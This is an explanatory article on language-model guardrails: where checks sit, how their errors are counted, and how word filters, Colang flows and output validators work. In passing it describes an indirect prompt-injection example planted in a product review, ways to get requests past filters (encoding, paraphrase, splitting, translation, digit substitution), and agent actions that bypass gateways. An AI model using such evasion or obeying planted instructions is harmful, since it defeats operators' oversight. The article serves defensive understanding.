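# How guardrails for language models moved from word filters to programmable rules and judging models

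## What a guardrail does and how its errors are counted

A guardrail for a large language model is a check that runs outside the model, which is called the guarded model. It inspects the model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions the model is about to take through other software, and it can block or change them. Companies put guardrails around chatbots to stop users from extracting dangerous instructions or other people's data, and around agents (language models that act by calling other programs) to keep them within what their operators allow. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more formally as an algorithm that takes a model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk.

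Developers also train the model itself to be safer. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A model trained this way refuses many harmful requests even without a guardrail. But improving it further requires retraining, which is expensive and impossible for a company that rents someone else's closed model. Such a company can still add a guardrail, because a guardrail doesn't need access to the model's weights.

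*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protection a guardrail can add by trying the same kind of attack on a model with and without trained classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The unguarded model refused 14% of the attempts, and the guarded one refused over 95%. The attempts were designed to get past safety training, so the 14% does not show how often the model refuses ordinary harmful requests. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the view in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

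A linear probe is a borderline case. It is a small classifier that takes as input the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes while predicting the next word. The probe depends on the model's internals, but it counts as a guardrail because it leaves the model unchanged and a separate program acts on its score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt a user writes to try to get around the restrictions on a model's output. The user might ask the model to play a character with no rules, or write the request in an encoding that safety training did not cover. A jailbreak is universal if it works on most questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues worry about these most, since a novice trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. Prompt injection puts instructions into the model's context to override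 the developer's. NIST calls it direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when an attacker plants them in a web page or document that the model later reads, in which case the user need not be malicious.

### Where a check can sit

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's assistant, "My kettle arrived broken, please refund order 8841", and includes a card number. The first check can happen before the model reads this message. A guardrail can look for a jailbreak and mask the card number, which the model does not need. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a widely known open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, calls this an input rail.

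The application then fetches text to help the model answer, such as the returns policy and the kettle's product page with its reviews. One reviewer has planted a line telling any assistant to refund double the price. The input check misses this line because it examines only the customer's message, which is harmless. A retrieval rail examines the fetched passages and can drop the one containing the planted line.

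Next the model proposes a tool call, a structured request to the shop's payment program with an order number and an amount. A check at this point, called an execution rail, can compare the amount with the price paid and the order with the customer's account. These comparisons have little to do with offensive or dangerous language, since a polite reply can accompany a refund to the wrong person. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), a paper on controlling what such systems execute, also separates the two, treating content guardrails and control over execution as complementary layers.

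The last step is the reply to the customer, where an output rail can catch a leaked address or a promise the shop does not make. NVIDIA has a fifth type, the dialog rail, which governs the order of a conversation. For instance, it can make the assistant confirm who the customer is before discussing a refund. Input and output rails are the most common of the five.

Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points where a guardrail can scan an agent on the Foundry platform: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. Developers can easily leave some of these points uncovered. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the developer gives the agent a violence filter only on user input and final output, nothing scans its tool calls or tool responses for violence.

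Some actions also bypass the points where a guardrail could check them. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, count fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. A common design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The simplest version is certain to check only one path, tool requests sent over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. An agent that starts a tool as a local process or opens its own network connection bypasses the gateway. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel covers far more paths but records little of what the actions contain. Toyoda and colleagues tested four paths in experiments and derived the outcomes for the others from the designs.

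### What happens after a flag

The bluntest response is to block the message, so the customer gets a fixed refusal or nothing. Redaction keeps the message and removes the offending part, as with the card number. Output checks can also ask the model again. Guardrails AI makes a toolkit for checking model output, and its *OnFail Actions* lists the options when a model has answered "damn you!". The developer can send the answer back to the model with an error message and request another, strip the bad word and return "you!", return an empty response, raise an error in the program, or let the text through and log the failure.

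A system can also hand the exchange to another model. OpenAI sends sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. Another option is to alert a person. Microsoft lets operators of agents set thresholds on live traffic that trigger alerts. The effect of a mistake depends on the response. A wrong alert wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, while a wrong block means the customer with the broken kettle gets no answer.

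### Counting the errors

A guardrail can fail in two ways. It can block something harmless (a false positive) or let something harmful through (a false negative). *When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024) has a neat case of both, a detector that must tell text that uses biased language from text that only mentions it. Flagging the mention is a false positive; taking a real use for a mention is a false negative. Five measures follow from counting these errors:

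- The **false positive rate** is the share of all harmless messages that the guardrail blocks.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of all harmful messages that it lets through.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful messages that it catches, or one minus the false negative rate.
- **Precision** is the share of its blocks that are right.
- **F1** combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low.

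For example, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a guard model with a precision of 73.72% and a recall of 92.16% on one public test set, which gives an F1 of 81.91%. About a quarter of its flags were wrong, which a reader could not tell from the F1 alone.

Most trained guardrails produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. The names of product settings can be confusing. In Microsoft's filters, "Low" blocks the most because it flags everything from low severity upwards. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives results for two prompt-injection detectors that balance the two kinds of error very differently. ProtectAI's detector had a false positive rate of 4.2% but caught none of the plainly harmful requests and only 8% of the indirect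 injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A recall figure is nearly useless without a false positive rate, since a guardrail that blocks everything has perfect recall.

Recall and false positive rate are not enough to predict how well a guardrail will work in use, because harmful messages are usually rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a guardrail that catches 90% of them blocks 900 harmful messages. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct. Raising that share to 64% with the same recall requires a false positive rate of 0.05%, or about 500 harmless messages blocked.

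In general, if a fraction b of messages is harmful, the guard's recall is R and its false positive rate is f, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. People who judge a detector by its headline accuracy tend to miss this, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee an agent's unethical action, corrects for it by computing precision as if 8% of cases were bad. It considers a monitor useful if its false negative rate is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that misses a quarter of the bad cases needs a false positive rate of about 2.8% or lower to reach 70% precision. At a base rate of one in a thousand, it would need about 0.03% or lower.

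Real base rates can be lower still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that conversations raising concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, and heise online's *ChatGPT* report gives OpenAI's estimate that about 0.01% of messages indicate psychosis or mania. The table applies the example guard, which has 90% recall, to each of these rates.

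| Target messages per million | False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (8%) | 1% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 64% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful messages, because it is calculated partly from precision. The guard with the 1% false positive rate scores an F1 of 0.94 on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. The same guard scores 0.15 on the million messages with 1,000 harmful ones.

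A guardrail's false positive rate also depends on which harmless messages people send. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a linear probe whose threshold was set using harmless prompts that contain alarming words. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The guarded models themselves refused 4% of the same prompts.

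The refusal rate, which is easily mistaken for the false positive rate, is the share of all traffic that a guardrail blocks, rightly or wrongly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of live traffic, meaning that its system flagged about 500 messages in every million. The guard in the table's third row has a *false positive* rate of 0.05%, but it blocks about 1,400 messages in a million, a refusal rate of 0.14%. Companies like to publish refusal rates because they can calculate them directly from the logs. To measure a false positive rate, somebody has to go through the messages and decide which were harmless, and a false negative rate requires the same work on messages the guardrail did not flag. Where harm is rare, the refusal rate still sets an upper limit on the false positive rate, since the wrong blocks cannot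 outnumber all the blocks.

Better engineering can eliminate both errors for some policies. For example, a program can exactly enforce a rule against printing a particular phrase. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that this is not possible for every policy. If a model can produce any finite text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For certain policies no such algorithm exists, and a computable guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The result does not show how often guards err in practice.

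### Five approaches that overlap

There are five main ways to build the check. Word rules block a message that contains a listed term or fits a pattern, such as the format of a card number. With programmed rules, a developer specifies in code or a policy language what a conversation or an agent may do, and a separate program enforces it. Classifiers with fixed categories are models trained on labelled examples to recognise a set list of harms. Judging models receive a policy in plain language along with the message, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. Developers also build classifiers for one severe risk, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and focus the training and attack testing on that risk.

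They arrived only roughly in this order. Google's sister company Jigsaw released Perspective, a trained model that scores comments for toxicity, in 2017. OpenAI's Moderation API followed in 2022 and Meta's Llama Guard in 2023. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) groups these two as classifiers with predefined categories. NVIDIA's Colang, a language for programming what a chatbot may say, also came out in 2023. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, aimed at one severe risk, date from January 2025.

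Guardrails still use word lists alongside trained models. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added word filters to its Bedrock guardrails in April 2024, the product already had trained content filters. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* now lists exact-match words, regular expressions (formal patterns for strings of characters), fixed harm categories, topics that the customer defines, and checks against logical rules. Prompts to Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, must pass both a keyword blocklist and a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, according to the company's description in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

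## Word lists and pattern matching

Word lists and patterns are fixed rules, the oldest of the five approaches. People who defend them mostly value their predictability. A shop that blocks a competitor's name knows before launch which messages the rule will stop. A trained classifier with frozen weights also gives the same message the same result every time, but nobody can tell how it will score a new message without running it.

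Checking a message against fixed rules such as word lists also takes an ordinary processor very little work, whereas a guard model has to run a neural network over the whole message. When a rule blocks something, a developer can find out why. According to AWS's *GuardrailRegexFilter*, Bedrock guardrails can return the rule's name, its pattern and the text that matched. If the block was a mistake, the developer edits one line, while correcting a classifier may mean collecting new examples and training it again.

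### From message to match

A simple text filter works in four steps:

1. It **normalises** the text, for instance by converting capitals to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces and replacing unusual versions of a letter with the plain one.
2. It **splits** the text into words.
3. It **compares** each word, and each short run of words, with the list. Amazon's filter accepts up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each, as AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* explains, and it has a separate profanity list that the company keeps updating.
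4. It runs **regular expressions** over the text, to find strings whose form is known but whose content is not.

Card numbers show the fourth step at its best. Trellix's *Credit Card Number (Mastercard)*, a page of documentation from a security company, describes a sixteen-digit number that begins with 51 to 55 or with 2221 to 2720. One of its patterns, in an equivalent notation, is

`\b5(1|2|3|4|5)\d\d \d{4} \d{4} \d{4}\b`

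Here `\d` stands for any digit and `\d{4}` for any four digits. The bracket allows any digit from 1 to 5 after the opening 5. The `\b` at each end marks the edge of a word, so the pattern cannot match part of a longer number. Trellix has separate patterns for numbers with hyphens and for numbers with no separators.

A customer's order reference, such as 5123 4567 8901 2345, can fit the pattern for a card number without being one. The Luhn algorithm, which the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn devised in the 1950s to catch typing errors, can often rule out such false matches. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits. For a genuine card number, the total is a multiple of 10.

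| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits as written | 5 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 7 | 8 9 0 1 | 2 3 4 5 | |
| After doubling | 1 1 4 3 | 8 5 3 7 | 7 9 0 1 | 4 3 8 5 | |
| Sum | 9 | 23 | 17 | 20 | 69 |

The total is 69, so the filter leaves the reference alone. If the last digit were 6, the total would be 70 and the filter would mask the reference as a card number. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit passes the checksum, so the check cuts false positives on random numbers by a factor of ten. Out of a million random sixteen-digit numbers, about 50,000 begin with 51 to 55, and about 5,000 of those also pass. The filter still catches every correctly typed card number that fits the pattern.

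Other numbers can still pass both tests by chance. A user of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, noticed that it flagged some timestamps as card numbers for this reason. One remedy is to check the surrounding text. Recognisers made by PDF Tools, a document-software company, raise a match's score if related words appear nearby.

The checksum also causes some misses, because any single wrong digit changes the result. A card number with one typing error fails the test and gets through the filter, even though the other fifteen digits are real. PDF Tools lets developers choose whether a failed checksum rejects the match or only lowers its score. Punctuation can also cause misses. Cisco's patterns require the same separator throughout, so they miss a number with a hyphen in one gap and a space in the next.

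Passwords and access keys often have no checksum, so detectors rely on other signs. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, describes a study of whether GitHub's programming assistant Copilot would produce keys that could be real. The study discarded a suggested string if it did not fit the key's pattern, was not random enough, repeated itself in an obvious way or contained a common word such as "EXAMPLE". Of 8,127 suggestions, 2,702 (33%) passed all four tests. The tests cannot show whether any of these strings still opens an account.

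### Where matching fails

In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Filters that replace offensive words with milder ones have turned "classic" into "clbuttic". Matching only whole words prevents both mistakes. A list of exceptions also helps. In the New Zealand town of Whakatāne, a wireless filter blocked searches for the town's name because it classified the name as sounding like a swear word, so the town added the name to the filter's list of permitted words.

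Neither remedy helps when the writer uses a listed word in a different sense. In 2003 a new spam filter at the House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill while Parliament was debating it. In 2006 a filter stopped a Manchester man's objections to a planning application from reaching the council because he had written about the "erection" of a building. In 2024 Facebook's filters treated "CP" as an abbreviation for child pornography, and CP Teens UK, a cerebral palsy charity, lost its page for a year. To get these cases right, a program needs information about the rest of the sentence or the writer, which a word list does not contain.

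Fixed lists are also easy to evade. When Craig Cockburn could not use his surname on Hotmail in 2004, the company first advised him to spell it with a zero in place of the "o". Anyone can use the same trick to get a forbidden word past a filter. A developer can respond by converting digits back into the letters they resemble, but this creates new false positives. For example, if 4 becomes "a" and 5 becomes "s", the house number 455 becomes "ass".

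Paraphrase and translation are harder to counter because the spelling may not look suspicious. Attackers replace suspicious words with innocent ones, encode the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or translate it into a language such as Zulu, in which a model's safety training is often weaker. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, lists these as ways to jailbreak the model itself. These techniques also get past an English word list, because the message need not contain the listed words. Extending the list to every language and euphemism would make it block many more harmless words.

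### Whose text a word list removes

The most detailed measurements of a blocklist's mistakes come from training data. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a collection of English web pages on which Google trained its T5 language model. The makers of C4 discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This filter used the same matching rule as a guardrail blocklist, though it was not itself a guardrail because it screened training data rather than live conversations.

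With every filter except the word list, the collection had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Adding the word list reduced it to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, a loss of about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving pages about 430. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule that blocks text after a single match will block long documents far more often than short messages, even if they are equally harmless.

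Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. They read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

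The list also fell unevenly on dialects. Using a statistical model built from 60 million tweets, the researchers estimated which variety of English each page was written in:

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These figures are removal rates. The false positive rates are unknown because nobody labelled how many pages in each dialect were actually offensive. The dialect labels are also uncertain, since a model built on tweets had to classify web pages, but errors in those labels alone are unlikely to explain a gap of almost seven to one. Dodge and colleagues give a plausible reason for part of the gap, which is that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and to whom, as with slurs that a group has reclaimed. They expect models trained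 on the filtered text to work worse for people whose writing is missing from it, and they recommend against using blocklists to build training datasets. Replacing the list with a trained classifier may not remove the problem, because classifiers can also have dialect bias.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later web collection that used fixed rules more cautiously in its first filtering step. That step excluded 4.6 million listed domains and scored the words in each page's web address by severity. Scoring allows a mild word to count for less than a severe one, which the C4 rule could not do.

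### Two historical cases: Copilot and ChatGPT

In 2021, GitHub's new Copilot contained a list of 1,170 words that stopped it from responding to a programmer's input or showing its own suggestion. NYU's *Banned* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found the list, which included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" as well as offensive terms. He called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

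GitHub had stored the words as hashes, numbers computed from each word that cannot be directly turned back into it. This removed one of the main advantages of fixed rules, because programmers whose suggestions stopped could not easily find the cause. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a user forum thread, programmers complain that the assistant stopped working on files that contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where age and gender are ordinary database fields. GitHub has not confirmed these reports.

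In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how the chatbot would start an answer, delete it and display an error message. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface did not have this problem, which suggests that a filter around the model in the ChatGPT app blocked the names.

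OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it fixed that error. It did not explain why the other names were blocked. Ars Technica attributes those blocks to complaints about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT named him as one of the guilty parties in a bribery case. According to the lawyers quoted by Fortune (2023), he had reported the bribes himself. But ChatGPT could name Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismisses the proposed explanations as speculation, though it allows that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats.

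The rule applied to everyone named David Mayer, so a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Because such a rule behaves predictably, attackers could also use it to stop ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could have put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

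### Fixed filters in current products

Current products use fixed rules more narrowly. Amazon's filter for personal data, described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, uses a trained model for built-in types such as names, addresses, passwords and AWS access keys. Developers add regular expressions for strings in formats specific to their business, such as booking numbers. When the filter redacts a match, it substitutes a label such as {EMAIL}.

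Trained detectors and patterns have different weaknesses. AWS says its trained detector can recognise a card from its last four digits alone, which a sixteen-digit pattern would miss. But the detector needs context, and AWS advises developers not to give it single words or short phrases. A booking-number pattern works equally well on a message that contains only the number.

Microsoft also combines methods. For card numbers, its data-protection product Purview requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test and ignores numbers that banks reserve for testing, according to Microsoft's *Credit card number*. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the methods for each type of data, such as a pattern and a checksum for cards, and a pattern and the surrounding words for dates. The security company Palo Alto Networks warns in *Predefined Data Patterns* that regular expressions are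 prone to false positives, and it pairs them with large language models.

Fixed rules also suit checks on an answer's format. If another program needs a date or a JSON record (a common text format for structured data), a parser can check exactly whether the model's output is valid, though not whether the date is correct.

Amazon's personal-data filter does not check the arguments a model passes to a tool or the results the tool returns. If an agent uses a tool to write a customer's email address to a file, the filter does not mask the address. Amazon's invocation logs, if a developer turns them on, also keep the original request, including anything the filter masked.

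Developers still have good reasons to run fixed checks first. If a rule stops a message at the input, the guarded model never receives it, which saves the cost of generating an answer. Wang and colleagues note this benefit for input checks in general. The message also doesn't need to go to a slower guard model. Fixed checks can also protect personal data. If a company masks card numbers in its own software before sending a message, neither the model's provider nor the provider of any later guardrail receives them.

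## Rules that developers program

A bank cannot stop its assistant from discussing politics by blocking a list of words. Customers use "party" and "tax" in ordinary questions about their accounts, and they can ask for voting advice in words that no list would contain. The bank usually cannot train the restriction into the model either, because it rents the model from another company. In *NeMo Guardrails*, which introduced NVIDIA's toolkit, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) argued that the bank should write such a rule itself, in a language that a separate program can read, and have that program enforce it.

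Developers can edit a rule that sits outside the model, and the rule still applies if they switch to another company's model. People can read it, which they cannot do with a model's weights. Like any dialog rail, it can also govern the order of a conversation, which a filter that checks one message at a time cannot do.

Before large language models, developers scripted conversations in systems such as Rasa and Google's Dialogflow. A classifier assigned each message to one of a fixed list of intents, and a dialogue manager then chose a prepared reply. Developers had tight control, but they had to foresee every intent and write every answer. Rebedea and colleagues kept the dialogue manager and used a language model to interpret messages and handle cases the rules didn't cover.

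### One question through Colang

NVIDIA's rule language, Colang, mixes English phrases with a layout borrowed from Python. A rule that keeps the bank's assistant off politics could look like this:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the government wrecking the economy?"
  "Which party would cut my mortgage payments?"

define bot inform cannot answer
  "I can help with your accounts, but I can't discuss politics."

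define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot inform cannot answer
```

Here `ask about politics` is a canonical form, a short standard description of what a message means, with three example messages below it. `inform cannot answer` is the assistant's reply. The flow connects the two, so a question about politics leads to a refusal.

Suppose a customer writes, "Would the opposition be better for my mortgage?"

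1. The toolkit converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then searches a database of all the developer's example messages for the five closest ones.
2. It puts those five examples and their canonical forms into a prompt, together with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. A language model reads the prompt and writes a canonical form for the new message. If all goes well, it writes `ask about politics`.
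3. The runtime, which is the program that executes Colang, looks for a flow that matches this form. It finds `politics`, and the next step in that flow is `bot inform cannot answer`.
4. The developer has supplied a reply for that step, so the runtime sends it word for word. Without a prepared reply, the model would write the refusal itself.

When no flow matches, the model also chooses the next step, with the five most similar flows in its prompt as a guide. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the built-in flow that calls the model has a priority of 0.9 and a developer's flow has a priority of 1, so a written rule takes precedence wherever one applies. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets. If a customer wants a flight, the model should generate similar steps. This saves the developer work, but it means the model decides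 what to do on every subject for which nobody has written a flow.

The developer can also see why the assistant responded as it did. NVIDIA's tutorial *Core Colang Concepts* prints a conversation with the canonical form under each message. If the assistant refuses to discuss an ordinary mortgage because the model misread the question as political, the developer can see the mistake and add an example to correct it. Programmers whose Copilot suggestions stopped in 2021 had no such record, because GitHub had hashed its word list.

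### The model still chooses the rule

Once the runtime has a canonical form that matches a flow, it follows the developer's rule exactly. But a model generates that form and can get it wrong. If the model labels the customer's question `ask about mortgage rates`, the runtime will execute the mortgage flow, and the assistant may well give its opinion of the opposition. The toolkit runs this step at temperature zero, which means the model always picks its most probable next word. This setting makes a misreading repeatable, but it doesn't reduce the chance of one.

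Dong and colleagues, who reproduced the toolkit in their own experiments, think its effectiveness also depends closely on how well it searches for examples. If the five closest examples are all about mortgages, the prompt steers the model towards a mortgage form. Ayyamperumal and Ge (2024), in *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails*, describe the general difficulty of building deterministic software on top of parts that are not deterministic.

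Rebedea and colleagues measured how often the model chose the right form. They turned each of the 77 intents in a public collection of banking questions into a canonical form with a simple flow, then tested three messages for each intent, 231 in all. The table gives the share each model got right when every available example was in the database. "Close match" means the toolkit also accepted a form whose wording differed from the developer's if its similarity score was at least 0.6.

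| Model | Right form, exact match | Right form, close match | Right next step, close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% | 73% |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32% | 62% | 64% |

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures do not show how a current model would perform, but they do show where errors come from. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 38% on exact matches because it kept rewording the forms. Accepting close matches nearly doubled its score, but it still chose the wrong next step for 27% of the messages. The developer must also set the similarity cutoff. If it is too low, unrelated messages can trigger a rule, and if it is too high, the rule misses forms that the model has reworded.

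A 27% error rate probably overstates the danger for the politics rule. The 77 banking intents are finely divided, and confusing two similar ones may do little harm. A question about an election is much less like a question about a lost card. But the test used ordinary customer questions, and someone who wants the assistant to talk politics can keep rephrasing until the model picks another form.

With one example per canonical form in the database, text-davinci-003 chose the right form 50% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65% with three examples per form and 77% with all of them. Rebedea and colleagues conclude that a developer needs at least three examples per form. For 77 intents, that means more than 200 example messages, as well as the flows and any fixed replies, and somebody has to revise them when the bank's products change.

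### Checks that a flow can call

A flow can also run a Python function. Rebedea and colleagues call these functions execution rails, and their toolkit came with three kinds for safety.

The moderation rails check the customer's message before the assistant answers and the answer before the customer sees it. Each rail sends a language model a yes-or-no question. The input rail's prompt contains the customer's message and the question of whether that message would make a language model break its moderation policies. The output rail's question is whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. The developer programs when to send each question and what to do with the result, but the model alone makes the judgement.

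The programmed part can also go wrong. In the code printed in the 2023 paper, the output rail blocks a reply if the letters "no" appear anywhere in the model's assessment of it. If the model answered "Yes, there is nothing harmful here", the rail would block a harmless reply because "nothing" contains "no", just as AOL's filter blocked "Scunthorpe" because of the letters inside it.

The fact-checking rail is for assistants that answer from documents. It prompts a model to judge whether the retrieved text supports the assistant's answer. The developer can limit the check to one topic, such as questions about an employment report, and have the assistant withdraw any answer that fails.

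For questions without a source document, the hallucination rail relies on the idea that invented facts tend to vary from one answer to the next. It has the guarded model answer the same question several times at a high temperature, which makes the answers more varied. A model then checks whether one of the answers agrees with the rest. If it doesn't, the assistant adds a warning that its answer may be wrong. The check cannot catch a mistake that the guarded model makes every time.

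Rebedea and colleagues tested moderation with 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpful ones from datasets published by Anthropic. The harmful prompts were the ones people had rated most successful at getting bad answers from a language model.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
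| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | about 99% | 2% |

In the rows without rails, "blocked" means that the model itself declined to answer. Because of its safety training, gpt-3.5-turbo already declined most of the harmful prompts, and the rails stopped about six more. The rails helped text-davinci-003 far more. Without them, it answered most of the harmful prompts, but asking it separately whether each prompt was harmful was enough to stop 87% of them.

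The 2% false positive rate comes from two prompts in a sample of 100, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%. The helpful prompts were also ordinary requests, and none was chosen because it sounded dangerous. Even if the true rate were 2%, only about 5% of blocked messages would be harmful if one message in a thousand were harmful.

The evidence for the other rails is thinner. On fact-checking, both OpenAI models reached an overall accuracy of 80%. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the test answers were correct and the other half were versions that text-davinci-003 had rewritten to look similar but go beyond the source text.

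The hallucination test consisted of 20 questions with a false premise, such as one asking when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded. On its own, text-davinci-003 never identified a question as unanswerable, and the rail caught 70% of these cases. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail raised the share of questions handled properly from 65% (13 questions) to 95% (19 questions). The paper's appendix gives the gain as 25%, a difference of about one question. Because every question had a false premise, the test could not measure how often the rail would flag a correct answer.

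### Validating the output

Guardrails AI, the other well-known early toolkit, checks a model's output rather than trying to steer the conversation. Its co-founder Shreya Rajpal had worked on self-driving cars before she started the company in 2023, as GeekWire reports. She was concerned about reliability, because a programmer who calls an ordinary software service knows what form the answer will take, but a language model may write a date as "9 October" one time and "next Friday" the next. In *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023) proposed running checks on each call to a model and accepting the output only if it passes.

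Dong and colleagues describe a three-step process. First, the developer writes a specification, an XML file in the version they studied, that lists the output's fields and the requirements for each. The toolkit then builds a guard from the specification, and the developer can add trained classifiers for qualities such as toxicity that a format rule cannot express. Finally, the guard wraps the model. When an output fails, the guard generates a corrective prompt, sends it to the model and checks the new answer.

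Suppose the bank's assistant has to turn "Send Maria 200 on Friday" into a record that the payment system can read. The model fills the amount field with "two hundred". The guard detects that the amount is not a number and sends the error back to the model, which then writes 200, and the record passes. The developer limits the number of attempts, so the application also needs a way to handle requests for which every attempt fails.

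Developers can also set Guardrails AI to repair the text, check it again and ask the model for another attempt only if the repaired version still fails.

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing each word as soon as the model produces it. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, repairing an output and asking the model again do not work with streaming, so a developer who streams can only log the failure or raise an error in the program. The company recommends raising errors in complex applications even without streaming, because the developer's own code can then decide how to handle each kind of failure.

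Dong and colleagues classify the two toolkits differently. Guardrails AI is a conventional program that calls trained models, while NeMo Guardrails uses a language model at every stage of a conversation. This difference holds for format checks. When a developer requires a phone number to match a regular expression, as in an example from the Guardrails AI code repository, the check doesn't use a model. But to check for toxicity or unsupported claims, Guardrails AI also relies on a model's judgment.

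### Effort, delay and the authors' own advice

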